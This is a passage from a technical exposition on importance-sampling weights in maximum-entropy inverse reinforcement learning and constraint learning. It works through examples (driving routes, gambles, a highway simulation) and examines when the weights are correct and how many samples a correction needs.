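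The mean of v also estimates Zθ, and the gradient of its logarithm equals the weighted average above. An observer can therefore differentiate the estimated likelihood with standard software. But the logarithm of a noisy average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true value, so the observer tends to underestimate log Zθ and overestimate how well the reward fits.

### Rationality and the scale of the reward

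Because only the product βR enters the model, behaviour alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets the temperature, 1/β, to 1 and interprets rewards in the resulting units.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake. They resolve it by assuming that the vector of reward weights has a known length. If the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative importance of the features is unaffected. This convention does not help with importance weights, which depend on the product βR however the observer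 divides it between β and R.

In the detour example, suppose the observer fits the penalty θ for a detour. The model takes detours at a rate of 1/(1 + e^θ), so the best fit to an observed rate d is θ = log((1 − d)/d). One detour in 100 decisions gives a penalty of 4.6, and one in 1,000 gives 6.9. If the demonstrator never takes a detour, no finite penalty fits best, and the estimate grows for as long as training runs.

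The learned reward is larger when the demonstrator is more rational. Training often begins with a reward near zero, which makes all trajectories almost equally probable. As the reward grows, the target distribution concentrates on fewer trajectories, so a proposal distribution that works early in training can be useless by the end.

Methods for learning a constraint usually assume that the reward is known. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that they do so because many combinations of rewards and constraints could account for the same behaviour. With the reward fixed, the observer can no longer set β by convention and has to estimate it.

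### One gradient step with four trajectories

Suppose a driver's reward depends on the number of slow stretches and hard turns along a route, with a current weight of −1 on each. Over ten demonstrations, the driver went through four slow stretches and made three hard turns, so the averages per demonstration are 0.4 and 0.3. A sampler picks the four routes below uniformly at random. Since q is the same for all four, it cancels, and each route's normalized importance weight is exp(Rθ(ξ)) divided by the sum of exp(Rθ(ξ)) over the four routes.

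| Route | Slow stretches | Hard turns | Return | Share of weight | Share with tripled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 | 64.4% | 95.0% |
| B | 0 | 2 | −2 | 23.7% | 4.7% |
| C | 2 | 1 | −3 | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| D | 1 | 3 | −4 | 3.2% | 0.01% |

With the current reward, the model's estimated average number of slow stretches is

0.644 × 1 + 0.237 × 0 + 0.087 × 2 + 0.032 × 1 = 0.850.

The same sum for hard turns gives 0.657. The gradient is (0.4 − 0.850, 0.3 − 0.657) = (−0.450, −0.357). With a step size of 0.5, the reward weights move from −1 and −1 to −1.225 and −1.179. Both penalties have grown because the driver's feature values are lower than the model's, so the next target will be sharper.

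Tripling the reward weights to −3 each is equivalent to modeling the demonstrator as three times as rational. Route A then receives 95% of the importance weight, so the four draws have an effective sample size only slightly above one. The estimated feature averages are 0.955 and 0.097, close to A's own features, and the gradient is (−0.555, +0.203). The next step would reduce the penalty on hard turns, largely because A happens to have none.

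If the sampler had missed route A, the other three routes would have given a gradient of (+0.303, −1.655), with both signs reversed. With the original reward, missing A would have given (−0.179, −1.545), which still has the right signs. Route A isn't especially good. The demonstrations have an average return of −0.7 under the original reward, so better routes exist that the sampler never drew, and reweighting can't add them.

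### A fixed sampler: relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The simplest design keeps one sampler throughout. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy that produces trajectories with distribution Q. Among all distributions whose average features match the demonstrations to within a tolerance, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence to Q. The solution is

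P(ξ) = Q(ξ) exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Zθ.

This is the Boltzmann model if the baseline Q gives every trajectory equal probability. Otherwise, the target distribution also depends on Q, and θ describes only how the demonstrator's behavior differs from the baseline.

The probability Q(ξ) is the product of the baseline's action probabilities, U(ξ), and the probabilities with which the environment responds to those actions. A sampler with action probabilities π(ξ) meets the same environment, so the environment's part cancels from the weight:

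v(ξ) = (U(ξ)/π(ξ)) exp(θ·f(ξ)).

The observer therefore needs to be able to act in the environment, but doesn't need a model of it. This was the method's main attraction, since earlier methods had to solve a planning problem for each new reward. The tolerances add a correction to the gradient that pulls each reward weight towards zero, which also makes the target distribution sharpen more slowly. But when outcomes are random, the exponential raises the probability of trajectories that earned a high reward by chance, as if the demonstrator could control those outcomes.

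Boularias and colleagues tested the method on three problems. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, it recovered a reward close to the true one from ten demonstrations and uniformly random sampling. A maximum-entropy method with a learned model of the dynamics did about as well. On a 50-by-50 grid, the new method found a reward similar to the expert's from only ten sampled trajectories, while the model-based method missed the goal's reward because its model was inaccurate. The third problem was the game of swinging a ball on a string into a cup, with 290 features and ten recorded human demonstrations. Once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to policies that always caught the ball in simulation.

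These results show that weighted samples can replace a model of the environment. They provide less evidence about the weights themselves, because Boularias and colleagues didn't run the method without weights or measure how uneven the weights became.

In the detour example, a fixed random sampler becomes less useful as the fitted penalty grows. With ten decisions, it goes direct at every step in about one of every 1,024 trajectories. At a penalty of 1, a batch of 1,000 trajectories is equivalent to about 144 equally weighted ones. At a penalty of 3, it is equivalent to about 2.5. At 4.6, the target distribution puts 90% of its probability on the all-direct trajectory, which the batch contains about once, if at all.

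### A sampler that follows the reward: guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, let the sampler improve along with the reward. They wanted robots to learn from demonstrations with a neural network as the cost, which is the negative of a reward. The method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current controller to collect a few trajectories.
2. Add them to all the trajectories from earlier rounds.
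3. Update the reward with the weighted gradient, using random batches from this pool.
4. Update the controller to earn more of the new reward, with a bonus for entropy.

The best proposal for estimating Zθ is the target itself. The entropy bonus in step 4 moves the controller towards it, as in Stocking and colleagues' sampler training. The controller doesn't have to match the target exactly, because the weights correct for the remaining difference. Finn and colleagues also limit the KL divergence between successive controllers, mainly because the simple local models they fit to the robot's motion hold only near the previous controller. The limit also keeps the controller from changing too much in response to a poor early estimate of the reward.

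The pool contains trajectories from many controllers, q₁ to qₖ. Finn and colleagues treat them all as draws from the average of these distributions, so the weight is

v(ξ) = exp(Rθ(ξ)) / [(1/k)(q₁(ξ) + … + qₖ(ξ))].

A trajectory's importance weight can be huge when the denominator is its probability under only the controller that produced it and that probability is small. Using the average probability across all the controllers keeps the weight moderate as long as at least one of them was likely to produce the trajectory.

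They also add the demonstrations to the pool. Without them, the estimated likelihood often grew without limit in practice. If no sample resembles the demonstrations, a flexible reward can rise on the demonstrations and nowhere else. The first term of the likelihood then increases while the estimate of Zθ stays the same. Once demonstration ξᵢ is among the M trajectories, the estimate of Zθ is at least exp(Rθ(ξᵢ))/(M q̄(ξᵢ)), where q̄ is the average distribution. It follows that

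Rθ(ξᵢ) − log Zθ ≤ log(M q̄(ξᵢ)),

with the estimate in place of Zθ. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the reward, so the runaway stops. The weights now require the probability of each demonstration under the demonstrator's own distribution, which nobody knows. Finn and colleagues approximate it by fitting a bell curve to the demonstrated trajectories.

A direct test of the weights used a simulated point mass and 40 demonstrations from four known distributions. The table gives the KL divergence between the learned and true behaviour, summed over 100 time steps.

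| Version of the method | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| True probabilities for the demonstrations | 231 |
| Estimated probabilities for the demonstrations | 273 |
| No entropy bonus for the controller | 726 |
| No importance weights | 9,145 |

Estimating the demonstrations' probabilities did little harm to the results. Dropping the weights, as some earlier work had recommended, multiplied the divergence by more than 30. The average trajectory was still about right, but the trajectories were spread much too widely around it.

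The formula for the weights suggests why. Leaving out the division by q amounts to fitting the model q(ξ)exp(Rθ(ξ)). The sampling distribution then accounts for part of the demonstrator's behaviour, so the fitted reward is too flat, and a controller trained on that reward alone is too random. The experiment is strong evidence that the weights help in a simple system with a known answer. But it removed the weights on samples and demonstrations together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

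The robot experiments test the moving sampler instead. On a task of placing a dish in a rack, guided cost learning succeeded every time with 90 sampled trajectories, while relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, using the same kind of neural network, always failed with 100. On a task of pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning succeeded 84.7% of the time and relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning 10%. In simulation, more samples generally didn't help the methods with a fixed sampler, because they came from the same unhelpful distribution.

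When Finn and colleagues used the finished reward to train a new pouring controller, its success rate was 34%, lower than the original controller's. They attribute this to the sampler's narrow coverage, which left the reward accurate only near the demonstrated motion. A sampler that closely matches the target distribution makes the importance weights more even but explores less.

### Reusing old trajectories while learning a constraint

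Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply the weighted gradient to constraints. They replace Scobee and Sastry's list of candidates with a neural network ζθ(s, a), which gives a number near 1 if an action is allowed in a state and near 0 if it is forbidden. Write ζθ(ξ) for the product of these numbers along a trajectory. The model is

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) ζθ(ξ) / Zθ,

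and the gradient has the same form as before, with log ζθ in place of the unknown reward:

∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ∇log ζθ(ξᵢ) − Eθ[∇log ζθ(ξ)].

Training a policy under each new version of the constraint would be slow, so they train one only occasionally and reweight its trajectories in between. If the policy was trained under an older constraint function ζold, the factor exp(βR(ξ)) appears in both the target and the proposal and cancels. The weight of a trajectory is

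ω(ξ) = ζθ(ξ)/ζold(ξ).

The correction here is between two constraints at the same rationality level. It doesn't make a nearly optimal sampler explore more.

This product can become very large or very small over a long trajectory. If the ratio is 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the trajectory's weight is about 0.00003. Anwar and colleagues instead weight each step by its own ratio, ζθ(s, a)/ζold(s, a), so each step in this example has a weight of 0.9. Their derivation treats the steps of a trajectory as independent and assumes that Zθ is close to Zold.

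Both approximations have drawbacks. Suppose the new constraint closes a bridge that the old policy always crossed. The full weight removes the whole trajectory, while the per-step weight removes only the steps on the bridge and keeps everything on the far side, which the constrained agent might never reach. Per-step weights have much lower variance, but they don't estimate the true gradient.

To limit drift, Anwar and colleagues make at most ten updates to the constraint function before they retrain the policy. They stop earlier if the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies reaches 10 in one direction or 2.5 in the other. The estimates use the trajectory weights. With ω̄ for the mean weight, and averages over the old policy's trajectories, the exact divergences are

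D(old‖new) = log ω̄ − E[log ω] and D(new‖old) = E[ω log ω]/ω̄ − log ω̄.

Anwar and colleagues use 2 log ω̄ as an upper bound on D(old‖new). This bound is not valid in general, because if the constraint gets stricter on every trajectory, ω̄ is below 1 and the bound is negative, but a KL divergence is never negative. Their bound on D(new‖old), E[(ω − ω̄) log ω]/ω̄, is valid and happens to equal the sum of the two exact divergences, so the limit of 2.5 restrains drift in both directions despite the faulty formula.

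However, the limit doesn't justify the assumption about Zθ. If ζ falls by half on every trajectory, the old and new policies are identical and both divergences are zero, but Zθ is half of Zold. Dividing whole-trajectory weights by their sum would make the assumption unnecessary.

The experiments also depart from the theory in their choice of entropy bonus. exp(βR) cancels only if the sampler follows the Boltzmann model at the demonstrator's β. Anwar and colleagues set the entropy bonus, 1/β, to zero, which corresponds to a perfect optimiser. Their policies still act with some randomness, but nothing in the training makes it match the Boltzmann model that the weights assume.

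The method nevertheless learned to avoid forbidden regions with two simulated walking robots, one of which had 113 state dimensions. Constraints learned with that robot also transferred to a simpler robot and to a version of the original with two disabled legs. Two competing methods produced constraints so broad that the new robots could hardly do their tasks. In a separate test on the other walking robot, Anwar and colleagues switched off the weights, the early stopping, or both, and concluded from averages over five runs that both matter. This is evidence that the method works better with its approximate weights than without them, but it doesn't measure how close the weighted gradient is to the true one.

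### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods keep the exponential weights but don't sample trajectories randomly. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, generate each new trajectory with an optimal-control solver, using the current reward. They weight it by exp(R(ξ) − R(ξ*)), where ξ* is the demonstration. They don't divide by q because a solver has no sampling distribution, so the sum compares the demonstration with a chosen set of alternative trajectories and doesn't estimate Z. The method accepts a step only if the solver's next trajectory is closer to the demonstration in its features or cost. On three simulated obstacle courses, it converged after six, two and two updates while keeping only the latest trajectory.

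In their comparison, an older method multiplied the exponent by a factor that rose as its samples approached the demonstration, and it ended with much larger cost weights than it needed. On one course, the penalty for obstacles outweighed the reward for reaching the target, so trajectories that started behind the obstacles never reached the target. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the solver-based method to human arm movements, with cost weights that change over time.

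Adversarial methods avoid the partition function. They train a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour, and obtain the reward from the classifier. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) describes maximum-entropy methods as still hard to scale to complex problems, and builds on the adversarial approach. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) identifies unstable training as a difficulty with the adversarial approach.

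For constraints, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a policy against each new version of the constraint. This takes more computation but removes the need to reweight old trajectories. The method of Anwar and colleagues is still a standard baseline, for example in *ILCL* (2025), which learns rules about the order and timing of events.

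## Checking that the weights match the way the demonstrator chooses

The weight exp((βd − βs)R) from Theorem 2 depends only on a trajectory's return. It is correct if the demonstrator and the sampler both produce trajectories with probability proportional to exp(βR). If either behaves differently, the weighted average converges to the wrong value, and drawing more trajectories only makes the observer more confident in that value.

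### Where the return-only weight comes from

An agent chooses one action at a time, so its choices have to combine in a particular way to give the trajectory formula. Define the soft value V(s) of a state as the logarithm of the sum of exp(β × remaining return) over every way of finishing the task from s. At the end of the task, V is 0. If action a earns reward r(s, a) and always leads to state s′, its soft value is

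Q(s, a) = βr(s, a) + V(s′).

A Boltzmann agent in state s takes action a with probability π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) is the state's value and the sum is over actions.

The log probability of one step is therefore βr(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). When we sum these log probabilities over a trajectory, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving βR(ξ) − V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. So P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ))/exp(V(s₀)), and the partition function is exp(V(s₀)).

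A soft value reflects the number of routes beyond a fork as well as their quality. In Ziebart and colleagues' example of three equally good paths, the branch that leads to two of them has a soft value log 2 higher than the other branch. The agent takes the two-path branch two-thirds of the time, and each path has probability one third.

The cancellation works only if each action has one possible result, all trajectories share a starting state, and each trajectory runs to the end of the task. The sampler must also follow the soft values for βs. Under these conditions, dividing the demonstrator's probability by the sampler's gives exp((βd − βs)R) times a constant.

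### Random dynamics reward luck

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe option with a return of 0 and a gamble that returns +1 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, for a mean return of −0.8. If the agent judges actions by their mean return, it gambles with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.8β)), which is 16.8% for a sampler at βs = 2 and 0.17% for a demonstrator at βd = 8. The table shows what happens when an observer reweights the sampler's trajectories by exp(6R).

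| Outcome | Return | Demonstrator | Sampler | Sampler after reweighting by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 99.83% | 83.2% | 10.9% |
| Gamble and win | +1 | 0.02% | 1.7% | 89.1% |
| Gamble and lose | −1 | 0.15% | 15.1% | 0.005% |

In the reweighted sample, the agent gambles 89% of the time and almost always wins. No agent can behave like that, because the gamble loses nine times out of ten. With these weights, each win counts as evidence of a good decision, even though the same decision also produced the losses.

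This error can lead the observer to infer a constraint that doesn't exist. Suppose one candidate constraint forbids gambling. A demonstrator at βd = 8 would obey it 99.8% of the time even if it didn't exist, so a safe choice is hardly any evidence for it. But the return weights put the ratio at 0.109, well below Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.905, so the observer would conclude that gambling is forbidden. When learning a reward, the observer would see far fewer wins in the demonstrations than the model predicts, and would wrongly lower the reward for winning.

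Small amounts of randomness matter less, but a large gap between the rationality levels amplifies their effect. If two actions have the same mean return but one has added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, reweighting by return favours the noisy action by a factor of exp((βd − βs)²σ²/2). When βd − βs = 6, this factor is 1.2 for σ = 0.1 and 90 for σ = 0.5.

Including the dynamics in the target distribution doesn't solve the problem. Gammelli and colleagues note that random dynamics also affect the distribution over trajectories, and the obvious way to include them is to multiply exp(βR) by the probability of the environment's responses. A win in the gamble then has a weight of 0.1 × e^8 ≈ 298, against 1 for the safe option, so the model predicts a win 99.7% of the time.

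Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the optimism to how this model computes an action's value. The formula is log E[exp(V(s′))], where E is the average over possible next states, and a single excellent outcome can dominate that average. Here the gamble's value is 5.7 under this formula, although the average of V(s′) is −6.4. Levine explains that the model in effect lets the agent influence the dynamics, subject to a penalty, which Gleave and Toyer express as −log p for choosing an outcome of probability p. A large enough return always outweighs this penalty, but no real policy can produce a trajectory with a probability higher than that of its least likely transition.

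One example of the problem is a shortcut that half the time reaches a goal worth 1 and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. A longer path always reaches the goal. The model penalizes the lucky outcome by only log 2, so it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut if the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough.

Recent work in other fields describes the same bias. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) finds it in planners that assume success and infer the actions that led to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. When the dynamics are deterministic, the bias disappears and the inferred policy maximizes return plus entropy, as *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) explains.

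Leaving the dynamics out of the target creates a different error. If every possible trajectory has probability exp(βR)/Z, an action with ten possible outcomes counts as ten trajectories, so the model predicts it ten times as often as an action with one possible outcome and the same return. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as "bonus entropy" from the environment, which draws the modelled agent towards unpredictable states.

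### The causal policy and the correct weights

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved the problem by measuring only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes them. Future states can't influence earlier actions in this model. Maximising this causal entropy, while matching the demonstrations' average features, gives

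Q(s, a) = βr(s, a) + E[V(s′)], V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The only change from the deterministic case is that E[V(s′)] replaces V(s′). Levine derives the same equations by fixing the dynamics and the starting-state distribution at their true values, so that only the policy can change.

The probability of a trajectory is now the probability of its starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each response. The starting states and the environment are the same for the demonstrator and the sampler, so their probabilities cancel from the ratio:

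w(ξ) = Π πd(a|s)/πs(a|s), multiplying over the steps of the trajectory.

In the gamble, this weight is 0.00166/0.168 ≈ 0.0099 for both a win and a loss, and 1.20 for the safe option. Multiplying the sampler's probabilities by these weights gives the demonstrator's probabilities in the table. The weights are known exactly, so their expected mean is 1 and the observer can use either the plain estimate or the self-normalised one.

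The relation to the return-only weight is clearer in terms of soft values. Let D(s) = Vd(s) − Vs(s), the difference between the demonstrator's and sampler's values for a state. Taking logarithms and adding up the steps gives

log w(ξ) = (βd − βs)R(ξ) − D(s₀) + Σ (E[D(s′)] − D(s′)).

The sum removes the effect of luck by comparing the value of each outcome with the value expected when the agent acted. For a win in the gamble, the return contributes +6 and the luck term contributes −10.8. For a loss, they contribute −6 and +1.2. Both totals are −4.8, so the two outcomes get the same weight. If the dynamics are deterministic, every luck term is 0.

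Computing πd requires the demonstrator's own soft values, which the observer can't get by adjusting the sampler's policy. Raising the sampler's action probabilities to the power βd/βs and normalising them can give the wrong policy. In the three-path example, agents at every rationality level take the branch with two paths two-thirds of the time. Raising the sampler's odds of 2 to 1 to the fourth power gives 16 to 1, which would mean the demonstrator takes that branch 94% of the time.

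On a small grid, an observer can calculate the soft values backwards from the end of the task, as McPherson and colleagues do. Their constraint ratio is exp(Vc(s₀) − V0(s₀)), where Vc and V0 are the soft values with and without the constraint. An observer who can calculate both exactly doesn't need sampling. For larger problems, the observer has to train an approximate policy at level βd and use its action probabilities in the weights. Sampling at βs is still useful because the trained policy would rarely take the detours of interest, but errors in the policy's action probabilities multiply over the length of a trajectory.

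The action-ratio weights give correct averages under the demonstrator model, so we can use them to estimate the model's term in the gradient when learning a reward. Even with these weights, the constraint ratio is not a simple average over trajectories, because McPherson and colleagues' recursion takes a logarithm before averaging over each action's outcomes.

Random dynamics also change what it means to obey a constraint. In McPherson and colleagues' grid-world test, each move had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the seven other directions, so a careful agent could land in a forbidden cell by accident. They allow any action whose chance of entering the cell is at most a set limit, 25% in this test. The deterministic method discards every trajectory that enters the cell, so it would count accidental entries as violations.

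A simpler correction works if the agent makes a single decision or commits to a full plan in advance. The observer can simulate each plan many times, average its returns, and use the average in the exponential. The gamble's average return is −0.8, so this gives it the correct weight relative to the safe option, e^(−4.8) ≈ 0.0082. The correction is not exact for an agent that reacts to events along the way.

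### Each starting state has its own partition function

The starting state is another thing the agent doesn't choose. Because Z = exp(V(s₀)), trajectories from different starts have different normalising constants, and the correct weight for deterministic dynamics is

w(ξ) = (Zs(s₀)/Zd(s₀)) exp((βd − βs)R(ξ)).

An observer who pools all the trajectories and leaves out the first factor gives each start an extra weight of Zd(s₀)/Zs(s₀). With weights of the form exp(βdR)/q, where q is the probability of the trajectory given its start, the extra weight is Zd(s₀). Starts that offer the agent high returns or many good options then dominate the average.

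For example, suppose that a driver's trips are identical except that half begin in rush hour, which adds one unavoidable slow stretch at a cost of 1. This cost applies to every route, so it doesn't affect the driver's choices. But with βd = 8 and βs = 2, it divides the weight of each rush-hour trip by e^6 ≈ 403. Rush-hour trips then make up only 0.25% of the weighted sample, compared with half of the demonstrations, so the model predicts almost none of the unavoidable slow stretches. Even at the true reward, the gradient would lower the observer's estimate of how much the driver minds slow stretches.

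The observer can fix this by simulating several trajectories from each starting state, normalising the weights within each state's group, and averaging the groups in proportion to how often the demonstrator starts in each state. Stocking and colleagues kept the starting states separate in their pendulum experiment. If the starting states come from a continuous range and the observer has only one trajectory from each, normalising within groups makes every weight 1. The observer then needs more simulations per starting state, an estimate of V(s₀) at both levels, or the action-ratio weights.

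When demonstrations start in different states, their joint likelihood involves a different partition function for each start. The best candidate constraint has the smallest sum of log(Zc(s₀)/Z0(s₀)) over the demonstrations. Stocking and colleagues averaged the violation rates instead. The two methods nearly agree when violations are rare, because −log(1 − v) ≈ v for a small violation rate v. They differ for candidates that block the usual route. Violation rates of 99% and 99.99% are almost equal in an average, but they contribute 4.6 and 9.2 to the log likelihood.

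### Samplers that are only approximately Boltzmann

Theorem 2 assumes that the sampler follows the Boltzmann distribution at βs. A trained policy such as Stocking and colleagues' only approximates that distribution and can differ from it wherever training was incomplete.

In the detour example, a sampler at βs = 2 should take each detour with probability 0.119. If training stopped early and the policy takes detours 20% of the time, its actual rationality level is log 4 ≈ 1.39. The weight exp(6R) adds 6 to this level, so the corrected sample describes a demonstrator at 7.39 instead of 8. The estimated ratio for one closed direct route is then 0.00062, while the true value is 0.00034. For three closed routes, the estimate is about 6.3 times too large.

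The observer can avoid this error if the policy's action probabilities are available, as they are for most learned policies. With deterministic dynamics and a given start, the probability or density of a trajectory is q(ξ) = Π πs(a|s), and the weight is

v(ξ) = exp(βdR(ξ))/q(ξ).

Guided cost learning uses this weight. Unlike Theorem 2's weight, it is still correct when the sampler is imperfect, as long as the policy gives every allowed action nonzero probability. Recording the action probabilities during simulation adds almost no overhead.

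Small errors in action probabilities compound over long tasks. Stocking and colleagues' pendulum task involved 60 decisions a second for five seconds, or 300 in total. If a policy's probability for every action along a trajectory is 1% too high, the trajectory's probability is too high by a factor of 1.01^300, or about 20. Dividing by the policy's actual q removes this error from the estimate, but using Theorem 2's weight does not.

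With random dynamics, dividing exp(βdR) by the action probabilities reintroduces the optimistic model. In the gamble, winning outcomes then get 99.7% of the total weight, more than they get with Theorem 2's weight.

### Plotting log-probability against return

The sampled trajectories can show whether the sampler meets these conditions. For each trajectory, the observer adds up log πs(a|s) to get log q(ξ) and plots it against the return. If the conditions hold, then

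log q(ξ) = βsR(ξ) − log Zs,

and all the points lie on one straight line with slope βs. A line with a different slope means that the sampler is at a different rationality level from the one the observer assumed. Parallel lines mean that the trajectories have different starting states.

In a deterministic simulator, points may scatter around the line because the policy is poorly trained or because the simulation stops before the end of the task, which leaves the soft value of the last state uncancelled. In a random simulator, some of the scatter comes from chance. A win and a loss in the gamble have the same log q but returns of +1 and −1, so no line with a positive slope can pass through both.

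The plot shows whether a correction based on return alone starts from the distribution it assumes. It can't show whether the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, since it uses only the sampler's trajectories.

### A highway study in which the weights made things worse

In *Sampling-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Safety Constraints*, Fischer, Eyberg and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted reward learning in simulated traffic. A car on a circular three-lane highway could keep its lane or move left or right, and a safety module blocked dangerous lane changes. The true reward was the car's speed, as a fraction of the legal maximum, minus 1 for each lane change. The expert was a policy trained with an entropy bonus and restricted to safe actions.

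The learning methods received 20,000 demonstrations of five time steps each and used 400 sampled trajectories per iteration. After each reward update, Fischer and colleagues trained the sampler a little further on the new reward. They then trained a policy on each finished reward and compared its average behaviour with the expert's.

| Method | Weight | Error in lane-change frequency | Error in speed |
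|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, unweighted | 1 | +3.1% | +0.3% |
| Relative entropy IRL | (baseline/sampler) × exp(r) | +93.0% | +1.5% |
| Guided cost learning | exp(r)/sampler | −30.0% | −3.9% |

Here r is the total reward over the five steps, and "baseline" and "sampler" are the probabilities that those two policies give to the trajectory's actions.

To find the cause, Fischer and colleagues gave each method the true reward and samples from the expert. The sampler was therefore already correct, so weighted and unweighted averages should have agreed. The unweighted averages were 0.72 for speed and 0.069 lane changes per step. Guided cost learning's weights changed them to 0.89 and 0.18. Relative entropy IRL's weights, with a baseline policy that imitated the demonstrations, changed them to 0.86 and 0.059. Neither weighted method would have stopped at the true reward, because the weighted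 averages no longer matched the demonstrations.

Fischer and colleagues blame the combination of importance sampling and safety constraints. In light traffic, the car earns a high reward and nearly every action is safe, so probability is spread over many trajectories and each is unlikely. In heavy traffic, rewards are low and the safety module leaves few options, so each trajectory is more likely. Dividing exp(r) by the trajectory's probability therefore gives light-traffic trajectories larger weights on both counts. They conclude that importance-sampling methods are poorly suited to constrained environments.

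Their equations and settings suggest a different explanation, which comes from analyzing the equations and not from a new experiment. For a constrained Boltzmann agent at a known level β, with one starting state and deterministic dynamics, every allowed trajectory has probability exp(βR)/Zc. Dividing exp(βR) by this probability gives every allowed trajectory the same weight, Zc. Constraints alone therefore can't make the weights uneven, however many actions the safety module blocks.

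Pooling trajectories from different starting states can produce the pattern that Fischer and colleagues describe, in which trajectories have high reward but low probability. The simulator placed between 30 and 60 cars at random, so the trajectories began in very different traffic. From any one start, a Boltzmann agent is more likely to choose a trajectory with higher reward. Across starts, a high-reward trajectory can still have low probability if the partition function Z(s₀) is large for its starting state. The safety module widens the gap between the partition functions by removing options in heavy traffic. Fischer and colleagues report no run without the module that would separate its effect from that of the varying starts.

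Random traffic probably adds to the problem. The car observes only its six nearest neighbours, and the other drivers have different preferences, so the same action in the same observed state can have different results. Weights based on exp(r) are larger for trajectories in which a gap happened to open. The five-step limit also departs from the formula, because the policies were trained for continuous driving and account for what happens after the fifth step.

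The entropy setting creates a separate mismatch. Fischer and colleagues list an entropy weight of 0.1 for training their policies. This weight is 1/β, so both the expert and the sampler act at about β = 10 under the stated reward. But guided cost learning's importance weights use exp(r), which corresponds to β = 1, so at the true reward they correct the samples to match a much less rational driver than the expert. That driver would make more unnecessary lane changes, which fits the rise from 0.069 to 0.18.

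However, the lower level can't explain the whole result. From a fixed start, mean return falls as β falls, but in the test with expert samples, the mean reward per step rose from 0.72 − 0.069 ≈ 0.65 to 0.89 − 0.18 = 0.71. That increase suggests a shift towards starts in light traffic, towards lucky outcomes, or both.

The same mismatch could explain why the trained agent made 30% too few lane changes while still doing well on the true reward. To match an expert at level 10 with weights based on exp(r), guided cost learning has to make the reward about ten times as large. Training a policy on that larger reward, with the entropy weight still at 0.1, would produce a driver about ten times as rational as the expert. The evidence is only suggestive, since pooled starts also affected the learned reward and a penalty on large parameters may have limited how much the reward grew.

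Another problem with relative entropy IRL in this experiment is that the baseline already imitated the expert. The method's target is the baseline's distribution multiplied by exp(r), so adding the true reward counts the expert's preferences twice, and a perfect baseline would leave nothing for the reward to explain. Fischer and colleagues then trained a new policy on the learned reward alone, so a better baseline shouldn't help much. When they used the true expert as the baseline, the agent changed lanes less often but also drove more slowly, and its total reward was about the same.

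Action-ratio weights would automatically pass the test with expert samples, because πd/πs is 1 at every step when the sampler and the demonstrator are the same policy, whatever the traffic, starting state or safety rules. The unweighted method has the same property, and it worked here because the sampler followed the current reward at the expert's own rationality level. It also had plenty of lane changes to learn from, about 138 in 400 five-step trajectories at the expert's rate of 0.069 per step. If a nearly optimal demonstrator took a detour once in 3,000 decisions, the same number of steps would contain fewer than one detour on average.

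## Working out how many samples the correction needs

Even when the weights are correct, a few large ones can dominate a finite batch. The relative second moment ρ measures how severe this problem is. For two Boltzmann agents with the same reward, deterministic dynamics and a single starting state, ρ depends only on the partition function. In simple models, an observer can therefore work out how many samples a correction needs before running any simulations.

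### The relative second moment from three partition functions

A trajectory from the sampler has weight v = exp((βd − βs)R), and the mean weight is Zd/Zs. Squaring the weight doubles its exponent, so the mean squared weight is

Es[v²] = Σ exp(2(βd − βs)R(ξ)) exp(βsR(ξ)) / Zs = Z(2βd − βs)/Z(βs).

Dividing by the square of the mean gives

ρ = Z(2βd − βs) Z(βs) / Z(βd)².

The three levels are equally spaced, with the demonstrator in the middle. The third level, 2βd − βs, describes an agent more rational than the demonstrator. Computer scientists use the same identity to estimate partition functions, for example in *Adaptive Simulated Annealing*.

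In the example with three trajectories, βs = log 2 and βd = log 10, so the third level is log 50. The partition functions at these levels are 1.75, 1.11 and 1.0204, so ρ = 1.0204 × 1.75/1.11² ≈ 1.45. Seven draws from that sampler are equivalent to about 4.8 equally weighted draws.

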